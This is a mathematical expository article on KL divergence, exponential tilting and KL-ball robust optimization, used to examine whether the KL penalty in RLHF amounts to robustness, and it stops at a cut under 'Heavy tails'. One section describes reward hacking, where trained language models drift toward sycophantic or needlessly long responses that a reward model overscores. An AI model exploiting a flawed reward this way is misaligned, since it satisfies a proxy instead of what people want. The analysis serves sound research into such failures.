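# Exponential tilting and KL-ball robust optimization as a rationale for KL-penalized choice

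## Relative entropy, tilted distributions and penalized choice

Under KL-penalized choice, an agent chooses among actions by maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference distribution over those actions. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Control theorists have worked with rules of this kind for about two decades, and the best-known use today is training language models on human feedback. The solution is always the reference distribution with each action's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This operation is called exponential tilting. Actuaries call it the Esscher transform, after F. Esscher, who introduced it in 1932.

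Exponential tilting also appears in distributionally robust optimization (DRO), where a decision-maker who distrusts a probability estimate picks the decision whose expected result is best under the worst distribution in a stated set. If that set is a KL ball, meaning every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the estimate, the worst distribution is typically also an exponential tilt, but towards bad outcomes. Whether an agent with a KL penalty is therefore in some sense robust, and to what, depends on details beyond the algebra the two problems share.

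### KL divergence

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outcomes. The KL divergence of Q from P is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right],$$

where dQ/dP is the density of Q relative to P. With finitely many outcomes this is the sum of Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)). The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat.

The formula needs the density, which exists only if Q gives zero probability to everything that has zero probability under P. Q is then called absolutely continuous with respect to P. Otherwise, the divergence is defined as infinite (Alquier, 2021, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*). The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

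Relative entropy is not symmetric. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads. Then KL(Q‖P) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because tails has positive probability under P and zero probability under Q. The order matters in what follows because, under a limit on KL(Q‖P), Q can reweight the outcomes that are possible under P, and even drop some, but it can't add new ones.

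The KL divergence in nats also shows roughly how much data a statistician needs to rule out P when the data come from Q. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* gives the rule of thumb that reducing the chance of wrongly accepting Q to δ takes about log(1/δ) divided by KL(Q‖P) observations. Two distributions with a small divergence are therefore hard to distinguish using data.

### Moment generating functions and tilting

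The moment generating function of a random variable X under P is M(s) = E_P[exp(sX)]. At s = 0, the first derivative of log M(s) is the mean of X and the second is the variance. For small s, log M(s) is therefore close to s times the mean plus s²/2 times the variance, and for a normal distribution that expression is exact. As s grows, the largest values of X dominate the expectation. So a log-moment formula, c · log E[exp(f/c)], depends on the whole distribution of f and not only on its mean.

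M(s) can be infinite. The MIT notes give the example of the cube of a standard normal variable, whose moment generating function is infinite at every s other than zero. A variable is light-tailed if E[exp(sX)] is finite for some s above zero, and heavy-tailed otherwise. Large deviations theory, which concerns the chance that an average of many independent draws is far from its mean, relies on a condition of this sort. The main theorem in *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) assumes that the moment generating function is finite in a neighbourhood of zero.

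Tilting P by a function f means multiplying it by exp(f) and dividing by E_P[exp(f)] so that the total probability is one. When f = sX, the divisor is M(s), and the tilt exists exactly when M(s) is finite.

A case with two outcomes is easy to do by hand. Let X be 0 or 1 with probability one half each, and let s = log 3. The factor exp(sX) is 1 for the outcome 0 and 3 for the outcome 1. Multiplying by one half gives 1/2 and 3/2, which sum to M(s) = 2. Dividing by 2 gives the tilted probabilities, 1/4 and 3/4. The tilt has raised the mean of X from 0.5 to 0.75, and its distance from P is

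$$\tfrac34\log\tfrac32+\tfrac14\log\tfrac12\approx 0.304-0.173=0.131\ \text{nats}.$$

By the rule of thumb above, an observer would need about 53 draws from the tilted coin to rule out the fair one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

There is a shortcut to the same figure: s times the new mean, minus log M(s), or 1.099 × 0.75 − 0.693 = 0.131. This holds for every tilt of this kind, and MIT OpenCourseWare files it under the slogan "Tilting trades mean for divergence". The trade is also the best available one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that among all distributions that give X a certain mean, the tilt with that mean has the smallest KL divergence from P. (With two outcomes the mean fixes the distribution, so there is nothing to compare. With three or more the result has content.)

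### KL-penalized choice

Call a distribution over actions a policy, and let π0 be the reference policy, the one that the agent pays for leaving. Given a reward r for each action and a penalty weight β above zero, KL-penalized choice picks the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The unique solution is π0 tilted by r/β. It exists whenever E_π0[exp(r/β)] is finite, which is always true if the reward is bounded above. The maximum value is β log E_π0[exp(r/β)], by the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

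Suppose the two outcomes in the coin example are answers to a question, with rewards 0 and 1, and π0 chooses each with probability 1/2. With β = 1/log 3, about 0.91, the best policy gives the better answer with probability 3/4. Its expected reward is 0.75 and its penalty is 0.91 × 0.131 = 0.119, for a net value of 0.631. Staying with π0 gives a net value of 0.5, since there is no penalty. Always giving the better answer raises the reward to 1, but the penalty rises to 0.91 × 0.693 = 0.631, which leaves a net value of 0.369.

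If one action's reward exceeds another's by β, the odds of choosing it over the other are e (about 2.7) times their odds under π0. The agent concentrates on the action with the highest reward as β falls towards zero, and stays near π0 as β grows. At any β, it never takes an action that π0 never takes, because the penalty would be infinite.

Dymetman describes how several fields derived this formula separately. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) found it in control problems that penalize steering a system by a KL divergence. Ziebart (2010) derived the version with a uniform π0, where the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness. Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) used that version in deep reinforcement learning with their soft actor-critic method. Researchers who fine-tune language models then rediscovered much of this work.

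In that last setting the reward is itself an estimate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a network that assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Developers then train the language model to score highly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the expected score over prompts and responses minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which is usually the language model before this stage of training. The score is a proxy reward, which the agent optimizes in place of what people actually want. The proxy error of a response is its score minus its true reward.

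### Three ways a good score can mislead

When an agent chooses an action for its high score, the result can fall short of that score for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The most familiar source of error in a score is sampling error, which arises when the data come from the right distribution but there are too few of them. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, pictures a selector who must send one archer to a competition, asks each candidate to shoot once, and sends whoever shot best. Poor archers sometimes get lucky, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that a lucky shot determines the choice. If each poor archer has a one-in-twenty chance of hitting the bullseye, the chance that at least one of fifty hits it is about 92%.

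Statistical learning theory quantifies the effect of selection. If a predictor whose loss lies between 0 and 1 is fixed before anyone sees the data and then tested on 1,000 independent examples, its true loss exceeds its average loss on the sample by more than 0.039 with probability at most 5%, by a standard inequality that Alquier works through. If the predictor is instead the best performer out of a million candidates, the margin rises to 0.092. The margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as candidates are added, and it shrinks towards zero with more data from the same source.

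Outside distribution shift is a change in the world between the check and the use. Suppose the selector has each archer shoot a thousand arrows indoors, but the competition takes place in a crosswind. The wind, rather than luck, would then explain a disappointing score, and another thousand indoor arrows would not have prevented it. This is a natural application for DRO. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They use the term "ambiguity set" for the set of distributions that the decision-maker guards against.

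However, a KL ball around a data set can express either worry. Kuhn and colleagues note that the centre of such a ball is typically the empirical distribution of past data, and that its radius can shrink to zero as data accumulate. Shrinking the radius is right if the worry was about sample size, but recording more indoor arrows is no reason to shrink it if the worry was about the wind.

In self-induced shift, the agent's behavior changes while the environment stays the same. Suppose an electronic target mistakenly awards points for hits on its metal frame. Nobody noticed this in testing because archers who aim at the bullseye rarely hit the frame. Once they train to maximize points, they aim at the frame. The score was accurate for the shots the organizers checked, but optimizing for it produces shots for which it is wrong.

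This problem is well documented in RLHF. During training, a policy can drift toward responses unlike any in the reward model's data, which receive high scores without being better. Hahami and colleagues cite sycophancy and needless length as recurring symptoms. They also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), who compared the proxy score with that of a stronger "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement and found that the two diverged as training continued.

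Checks on the reference policy can miss this. Suppose that π0 produces a certain bad response once in a million times, and that the reward model wrongly scores it 14β above all other responses, which it scores equally. Someone who inspects a thousand responses from π0 has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the bad one. Tilting multiplies its odds by exp(14), about 1.2 million, so the trained policy produces it more than half the time. The penalty still applies, but at this β the false reward outweighs it.

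The agent controls how far it moves from π0, which KL(π‖π0) measures directly, but it does not control how far the wind changes. A penalty on the divergence therefore acts on the cause of self-induced shift and has no comparable effect on external changes.

### Two defences of the penalty

One defence of the KL penalty is that it guards against sampling error. PAC-Bayes bounds are guarantees about predictors drawn at random from a distribution ρ, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. The bounds include a penalty for this choice, which is roughly the KL divergence of ρ from a prior distribution fixed beforehand and replaces the logarithm of the number of candidates. A learner who wants a good guarantee thus has a reason to trade performance on the sample against closeness to the prior, as in KL-penalized choice. In this argument the learner varies its own distribution, while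 the distribution that generates the data is unknown but fixed.

The other defence appeals to robustness. Here the distribution that varies is over outcomes in the world. The agent commits to a decision, and an imagined adversary then searches for the worst case by changing the distribution of outcomes from P to some Q. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P.

Both arguments rest on the same algebra, which relates an exponential moment to a KL divergence, and they are easy to confuse. Hahami and colleagues use both kinds of divergence in one paper. The agent's is between π and the reference model, and the adversary's is between a pessimistic distribution of rewards and the believed one. They give the two the same coefficient β for simplicity, but warn that the coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide".

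The question is whether robustness to distribution shift justifies KL-penalized choice better than generalization bounds do. The penalty seems to have the form of the PAC-Bayes argument, since it restrains the agent's own distribution and the objective contains no adversary. But the problem language-model developers hope to limit with it is a distribution shift, which more data from π0 would do little to fix. To call the penalty a form of robustness, one has to show that penalizing the agent's movement has the same effect as penalizing an adversary's, and specify which changes in the world or the reward that adversary could cause.

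## How the worst case over a KL ball becomes a log-moment formula

A KL ball usually contains infinitely many distributions, so an agent can't find the worst one by checking them in turn. Kuhn and colleagues call this search "nature's subproblem" and regard it as what distinguishes DRO from other kinds of optimization. For a KL ball, a formula in a 1976 paper by the probabilists Donsker and Varadhan reduces the search to choosing one number.

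### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

Let f be any function of the outcome for which E_P[exp(f)] is finite, and write P_f for P tilted by f. The density of P_f relative to P is exp(f)/E_P[exp(f)]. Now take any Q that has a finite KL divergence from P and gives f a finite mean. Dividing one density by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{dQ}{dP_f}=\log\frac{dQ}{dP}-f+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{f}].$$

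The last term is a constant. Taking the expectation of both sides under Q and moving terms across gives

$$\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{f}]=\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_f).$$

The left side does not depend on Q. Whatever Q is, the bracket therefore falls short of the left side by exactly KL(Q‖P_f), which is never negative and is zero only when Q is P_f. Hence

$$\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{f}]=\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\},$$

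and the tilt P_f is the only maximizer. (For some unbounded f the tilt itself has an infinite divergence from P. The bracket then approaches the left side without reaching it.) Setting f to r/β and multiplying by β gives the value of KL-penalized choice.

This proof relies only on the fact that KL divergence is never negative, which follows from the inequality log y ≤ y − 1. With finitely many outcomes, −KL(Q‖P) is the sum of Q(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes with Q(x) > 0. The inequality bounds this sum above by the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the same outcomes, which is at most zero. The KL divergence is zero only if P and Q are equal.

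The fair coin tilted by f = X log 3, for which the left side is 0.693, makes the identity concrete. For three choices of Q, with rounded figures:

| Q's probability of 1 | E_Q[f] | KL(Q‖P) | Bracket | KL(Q‖P_f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.144 |
| 3/4 | 0.824 | 0.131 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.288 |

The last two columns add up to 0.693 in every row.

Dymetman reaches the formula by the same kind of algebra, starting from a slightly more general identity. Write P_s for P tilted by sX. For any two values a and b at which the moment generating function M is finite,

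$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_b)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_a)=\log M(b)-\log M(a)+(a-b)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

Setting a = 0 recovers the identity above, because P_0 is P. No step needs differentiation or convex function theory, whereas classical treatments derive many of the same results by separate and heavier arguments. Physicists know the formula as a variational principle for free energy. Machine-learning researchers use it as the "evidence lower bound", where the bracket is the bound and KL(Q‖P_f) is the gap.

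The formula has a converse, which recovers the divergence from the exponential moments:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sup_f\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{f}]\Big\},$$

where f ranges over bounded functions. Agrawal and Horel (2021), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, attribute this version to Theorem 5.2 of Donsker and Varadhan's paper. Half of it is already in hand, since dropping the non-negative gap from the identity leaves KL(Q‖P) at least as large as the bracket on the right for every f. Equality holds at f = log(dQ/dP), because then E_P[exp(f)] is 1 and E_Q[f] is the divergence. If that function is unbounded, cutting it off at higher and higher levels approaches the same value. And if Q gives positive probability to something that P rules out, f can be as large as one likes there at no cost to the second term, so the supremum is infinite,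 as the definition requires.

So any f gives a lower bound on the divergence. For the tilted coin, f = X gives 0.130 and f = 2X gives 0.066, against a true value of 0.131. Researchers use this to estimate divergences between distributions they cannot write down, by searching a tractable class, such as neural networks, for an f that gives a high bound.

### From a ball to a price

Fix a decision, and let R be the reward it earns, which depends on the outcome. The worst expected reward over the ball is

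$$V(\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The derivation begins by replacing the unknown distribution Q with its likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP, a non-negative function with E_P[L] = 1. This loses nothing, since every Q in the ball has such a density. Both quantities in the problem then become expectations under P:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R]=\mathbb{E}_P[LR],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[L\log L].$$

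The first is linear in L, and the second is convex because y log y is convex. The adversary's problem is therefore convex, even though the unknown is a function.

Next, instead of forbidding the adversary to go beyond ε nats, charge it λ for each nat it uses and give it a rebate of λε. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[LR]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_P[L\log L]-\varepsilon\big),$$

which the adversary minimizes over all likelihood ratios. Any L inside the ball uses at most ε nats, so for it the second term is zero or negative. The minimum of the Lagrangian can therefore never exceed V(ε). At every price, it is a floor under the worst case.

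The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives that minimum directly. Leaving the rebate aside, the adversary minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[-R/\lambda]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big).$$

The bracket is the one in the formula, with f = −R/λ. Its maximum is log E_P[exp(−R/λ)], and the maximizer is P tilted by −R/λ, which may be written Q_λ. The floor at price λ is therefore

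$$g(\lambda)=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-R/\lambda}]-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve this inner problem with calculus instead. They perturb L in an arbitrary direction and set the derivative to zero. For rewards, this makes R + λ(log L + 1) the same for every outcome, so log L is a constant minus R/λ, and the condition E_P[L] = 1 determines the constant. According to Hu and Hong, earlier authors, including the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, found the same expression heuristically and then verified it with Jensen's inequality.

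It remains to show that the highest of these floors touches V(ε). Differentiating g with respect to λ, and using the fact that the divergence of the tilt from P is E_{Q_λ}[−R/λ] − log E_P[exp(−R/λ)], gives

$$g'(\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(Q_\lambda\,\|\,P)-\varepsilon.$$

At a high price, the adversary uses fewer than ε nats, and lowering the price raises the floor. At a low price it uses more than ε, and the price should go up. At the best price, λ*, it uses exactly ε. The tilt then lies on the surface of the ball, the charge and the rebate cancel, and g(λ*) equals the expected reward under the tilt. So there is a distribution in the ball whose expected reward equals a floor for the whole ball. It must be the worst one, and

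$$\inf_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[R]=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-R/\lambda}]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

Optimization researchers call this equality strong duality. Kocuk (2020) proves it for finitely many outcomes in *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications*, using a standard argument that needs only one distribution whose divergence from P is strictly less than ε. P itself qualifies, since its divergence from P is zero and ε is positive.

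Several groups contributed parts of this result. Hansen and Sargent brought the priced problem into economics, where they used it to design policies for people who doubt their own models. Calafiore (2007) used a KL ball for choosing investment portfolios. Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors then worked out the theory for a wide family of divergences, of which KL is one, for quantities that take finitely many values. Hu and Hong extended the KL result to discrete or continuous distributions and to unbounded rewards, provided that the lower tail of the reward is light. (With a heavy lower tail, the worst case is minus infinity at every positive radius.)

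The formula also simplifies the decision-maker's problem. Robust choice has two layers, with the agent maximizing over decisions and the adversary minimizing over distributions. After the substitution, the agent just maximizes over the decision and λ together. Hu and Hong show that this joint problem involves only expectations under P and is convex whenever the original one is, so any local optimum is also global. An agent who can draw samples from P can replace those expectations with averages, without ever representing an alternative distribution.

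### Large radii

The argument above assumed that the adversary uses exactly ε nats for some λ > 0. This can fail when the reward has a lowest possible value and P gives that value a positive probability κ. As λ falls towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches P conditioned on the lowest reward. The divergence of this limit from P is log(1/κ), so whenever ε ≥ log(1/κ), the adversary can make the lowest reward certain. The optimal λ is then zero, the first term of g tends to the lowest reward as λ falls, and V(ε) equals that reward.

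Hu and Hong state that the optimal multiplier on the KL constraint is zero if and only if the reward has a lowest value, κ is positive and ε ≥ log(1/κ). Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, applies the dual to rationally inattentive people who distrust their prior beliefs, and asserts that every positive radius has a corresponding positive multiplier. With finitely many states, this holds only for radii below log(1/κ).

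If the lowest reward has no probability mass, as with a continuous distribution, κ is zero and the threshold is infinite. The worst-case expected reward then approaches the lowest reward as the radius grows, but never reaches it.

Kocuk uses a related limit to choose radii. On a finite set of outcomes, the largest possible divergence from P is log(1/p), where p is the probability of P's least likely outcome. A distribution that puts all its probability on that outcome reaches this maximum. For 100 distinct, equally weighted observations, the maximum is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, Kocuk set the radius at up to a quarter of the maximum and tested the resulting orders on new demand data. Costs were slightly higher on average than without robustness, but they varied less and the worst ones were lower.

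Hu and Hong concede that they have no practical rule for choosing ε for continuous distributions, but they prove an equivalence that gives ε a second meaning. For each λ, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that R is below a level c by E_P[exp((c − R)/λ)]. If c is the worst-case mean reward over the ball, V(ε), and λ is chosen to minimize the bound, the bound equals exp(−ε). A single draw from P therefore falls below V(ε) with probability at most exp(−ε), which is about 5% for a radius of 3 but 61% for a radius of 0.5. The bound is loose (for a normal distribution and a radius of 3, the true probability is about 0.7%), but it suggests that guarding against a wrong distribution and guarding against bad luck under the right one involve much the same calculation.

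### Success or failure

Suppose a decision succeeds with probability 0.9 under P, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At a price of λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of success by exp(−1), about 0.368, and leaves the probability of failure alone. The weights are 0.331 and 0.1, which sum to 0.431. Dividing by the sum gives a success probability of 0.331/0.431, or about 0.768. The divergence of this distribution from P is

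$$0.768\log\frac{0.768}{0.9}+0.232\log\frac{0.232}{0.1}\approx 0.073\ \text{nats}.$$

So 0.768 is the worst success probability in a ball of radius 0.073. The dual formula gives the same value at λ = 1, where −log 0.431 is 0.841 and subtracting 0.073 leaves 0.768. Other values of λ give valid but lower bounds at the same radius, such as 0.716 at λ = 0.5 and 0.727 at λ = 2. If the radius is at least log 10, about 2.3 nats, the adversary can make failure certain.

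With only two outcomes, both possible, every distribution is a tilt of every other, so the adversary chooses only how far to tilt. If one option has a higher nominal success probability than another, its worst-case success probability over a ball of the same radius is also higher. Hu and Hong prove that the option that is best at the outset therefore remains best as the radius grows, until all options have a worst case of zero and tie. An agent that only counts successes and failures can compute its worst case, but has no reason to change its choice because of the KL ball.

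Taking the worst case over the ball can change whether any option is good enough. Suppose an engineer requires the failure probability to stay below 5% for every distribution in the ball. By Hu and Hong's calculations, the failure probability under P must then be no more than 2.5% at a radius of 0.01, no more than 0.27% at a radius of 0.1, and below about 4 in 100 billion at a radius of 1. A radius of 1 nat therefore lets the adversary make a rare bad outcome vastly more likely, even though the number looks small.

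### Normally distributed rewards

If R is normal under P with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-moment is exact and simple:

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-R/\lambda}]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The dual therefore maximizes μ − σ²/(2λ) − λε. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ* = σ/√(2ε), and substituting this back gives

$$V(\varepsilon)=\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying a normal density by exp(−R/λ) and renormalizing gives another normal density with the same variance and a mean lower by σ²/λ. The worst distribution is the one at λ*, where the mean falls by σ√(2ε). For example, with μ = 10, σ = 2 and ε = 0.02, λ* is 10 and the worst mean is 9.6.

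The adversary could choose a distribution of any shape, including one with a fat lower tail, but it only shifted the original one. Hu and Hong check this by restricting the adversary to normal distributions from the start, and they get the same answer. They also treat several assets with jointly normal returns, where the worst mean of a portfolio is its nominal mean minus √(2ε) standard deviations. Robust choice over a KL ball then becomes the familiar trade-off between average return and volatility.

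### Small radii

For other distributions, the normal case is a guide to what happens when ε is small. The best price is then high, and at a high price only the first few moments of R matter. Keeping the mean and the variance gives

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-R/\lambda}]\approx\mathbb{E}_P[R]-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(R)}{2\lambda}.$$

Subtracting λε and maximizing over λ, as before, leads to the mean minus √(2ε · variance). Keeping the third moment as well adds one more term:

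$$V(\varepsilon)\approx\mathbb{E}_P[R]-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_P(R)}+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(R-\mathbb{E}_P[R])^3\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_P(R)}.$$

The extra term is negative for rewards that are usually good and occasionally terrible, so the first two terms alone overestimate the worst-case reward. The decision with a 90% success rate is an example. At ε = 0.073, the mean and variance give a worst case of 0.785, and adding the third moment lowers it to 0.766, compared with the true value of 0.768.

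Because of the square root, the worst-case mean falls much faster per nat near P than farther away. Increasing the radius from zero to 0.005 nats lowers it by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and lowering it by another tenth takes another 0.015 nats. By the rule of thumb for hypothesis testing, an observer would need nearly 1,400 draws to detect a shift of 0.005 nats with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, so a shift large enough to visibly affect the mean can easily go undetected.

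If the reward is bounded, there is also a guarantee for radii that are not small. Agrawal and Horel rewrite the converse formula in a centred form,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sup_f\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{f-\mathbb{E}_P[f]}\big]\Big\}.$$

The first two terms measure how far Q moves the mean of f, and the last is a penalty for how much f varies under P. For f = −sR with R between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma shows that this penalty is at most s²/8. Choosing s to make the bound as tight as possible then shows that no Q within ε nats of P can lower the mean of R by more than √(ε/2). This bound is a form of Pinsker's inequality, and it matches the small-radius formula when the variance of R under P is 1/4, the largest possible for a reward in that range.

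### Fixed radius and fixed price

In the derivation, λ was a device for finding the worst case at a given radius. One can also fix λ and dispense with the radius. The value of a decision is then

$$W(\lambda)=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-R/\lambda}],$$

and the adversary may go as far as it likes so long as it pays. Hansen and Sargent named the two versions "constraint preferences" and "multiplier preferences". With co-authors, they showed how both relate to other accounts of caution; Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, connect several two-player games against a malign nature with one another, with the rule of maximizing the worst expected utility, and with an older criterion from control theory that penalizes risk.

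In the simple setting here, risk aversion alone gives exactly the same formula. Suppose someone has no doubts about P, but their utility from a reward R is −exp(−R/λ), which makes large losses weigh heavily. The guaranteed reward they would accept in place of the gamble is −λ log E_P[exp(−R/λ)], which equals W(λ). QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* distinguishes dislike of risk from dislike of not knowing the probabilities. For a fixed λ, however, we can't tell from someone's choices among gambles under P which of the two explains them.

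For any one decision, the adversary picks the same tilt in the constrained and penalized versions if the radius ε is below the threshold at which the adversary can force the lowest reward and the penalty weight is λ*, the optimal weight for that radius. The two values then differ only by λ*ε. Melo describes λ* as the shadow price of the radius, meaning the rate at which the worst-case reward falls as the ball grows.

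But λ* depends on the decision. For normal rewards with standard deviation σ, it is σ/√(2ε), so quadrupling the standard deviation quadruples λ*. Ranking decisions at a common λ is therefore not equivalent to ranking them at a common radius. Suppose decisions A and B have normal rewards, A with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and B with mean 12 and standard deviation 4. At a radius of ε = 0.125, λ* is 2 for A and 8 for B.

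| Decision | Worst mean at radius 0.125 | Value at price 2 | Value at price 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 9.75 | 9.94 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 11 |

B is better at the fixed radius, but A is better at a fixed penalty of 2 per nat, because the adversary gains more from attacking B and no longer has a limit on how far it can shift the distribution. It shifts A by 0.125 nats, which lowers the mean by 0.5, and B by 2 nats, which lowers the mean by 8. For a normal reward, a fixed radius subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, while a fixed penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance, which grows much faster as the reward is scaled up.

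Still, a decision that wins at a given radius must also win at its own matching λ, because the fixed-radius problem maximizes W(λ) − λε over decisions and λ together. B, for example, wins at its matching λ of 8. The reverse can fail. A wins at λ = 2, where the adversary's response to it has a KL divergence of 0.125 nats, yet A loses at a radius of 0.125. The reverse does hold if decisions vary continuously and the joint problem is smooth and has the convex structure described above. An agent with a fixed λ then picks a decision that is also optimal for some radius, though it may rank the rejected options differently.

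Changing the units of reward can change which decision a fixed KL penalty coefficient favors, but not which one a fixed radius favors, because the coefficient is measured in reward per nat and the radius in nats. Suppose the rewards of A and B are measured in units ten times as large, so that the means become 1 and 1.2 and the standard deviations 0.1 and 0.4. The ranking at a radius of 0.125 stays the same. With a coefficient of 2, the values are now about 1.00 for A and 1.16 for B, so the preferred decision switches from A to B. Dividing the coefficient by ten as well would keep the original choice.

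In Hansen and Sargent's 2016 slides for *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, the constraint version fixes a set of models that does not depend on the plan being evaluated, while the multiplier version fixes only the penalty. A person who chooses ε is therefore making a claim about how wrong P might be, which data could support or undermine. Choosing λ implies such a claim only once the person also specifies a decision and the scale of its rewards.

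## Which distribution shifts a KL ball covers

A radius in nats limits how wrong P might be, but the number alone does not show which errors it allows. Suppose a machine earns 1 on a good day and 0 on a bad day. Under P the two are equally likely, apart from a one-in-a-million chance of a fire, which loses 100. The mean reward is about 0.5. Next year, bad days might rise to 70%, the fire's probability might rise to 1%, or a flood that nobody included in P might occur on 1% of days and lose 200 each time. If Q is next year's distribution, KL(Q‖P) is 0.082 nats for the change in bad days, 0.082 for the fire and infinite for the flood.

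### Outcomes that P rules out

Because P rules out the flood, so does every distribution Q in a KL ball around P, however large the radius. Kuhn and colleagues trace this to the function y log y, which turns each likelihood ratio y into a contribution to the divergence. The function grows faster than y, so if Q gives an outcome a fixed probability, the divergence rises without limit as P's probability for that outcome falls to zero.

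The restriction is most severe when P is a list of past observations. If P is a record of 1,000 days, the worst case can never be lower than the worst day on record. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2025) points out that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around a finite sample never contains it. The sample puts all its weight on finitely many points, where a continuous distribution puts none.

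A smooth model is in principle a better centre, because it gives some weight to values between and beyond the observed ones. But software often replaces the model with random draws from it, and the ball then covers only distributions over the drawn values. One method in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) centres the ball on a Bayesian forecast approximated with 2,500 samples, so increasing the radius beyond log 2,500, or about 7.8 nats, has no effect.

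Another remedy is to add an outcome called "anything else" to P, with a small probability and a bad reward. Shifting probability to the flood then gives a finite KL divergence, but someone has to make up the new outcome's probability and reward.

### Rare outcomes

The cheapest way to raise an outcome's probability from p to q is to scale all the others down in proportion. The cost is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

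For the fire, the first term is 0.01 × log 10,000, or 0.092, and the second is about −0.010, which gives 0.082 nats. A rise to 1% from one in a thousand has a divergence of 0.014 nats. From one in a trillion the divergence is 0.22, and even from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it is only 2.2. It is infinite if the starting probability is zero, so no KL ball of finite radius covers that shift.

KL divergence measures how easily data would reveal a change, not how much harm the change would do. By the rule of thumb for hypothesis testing, about 84 days of observation would distinguish either the extra bad days or the extra fires from P. Each bad day adds weak evidence, whereas a single fire is nearly conclusive.

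The worst-case distribution does depend on how harmful each outcome is. At a radius of 0.082, the adversary concentrates almost entirely on the fire, raising its probability to about 1%, while the probability of a bad day rises only from 50% to 52%. The mean reward falls from 0.5 to −0.52. The small-radius formula is badly wrong here, even though the radius looks small. Using only the mean and variance, it gives a worst case of 0.29, and adding the third moment lowers this only to 0.19.

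This pessimism is reasonable if the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, because few such figures rest on millions of observations and a guess could well be wrong by a factor of 10,000. If the figure instead follows from well-tested engineering, a ball meant to allow for ordinary drift in the share of bad days also includes distributions that make the catastrophe far more likely than anyone has reason to expect.

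### Heavy tails

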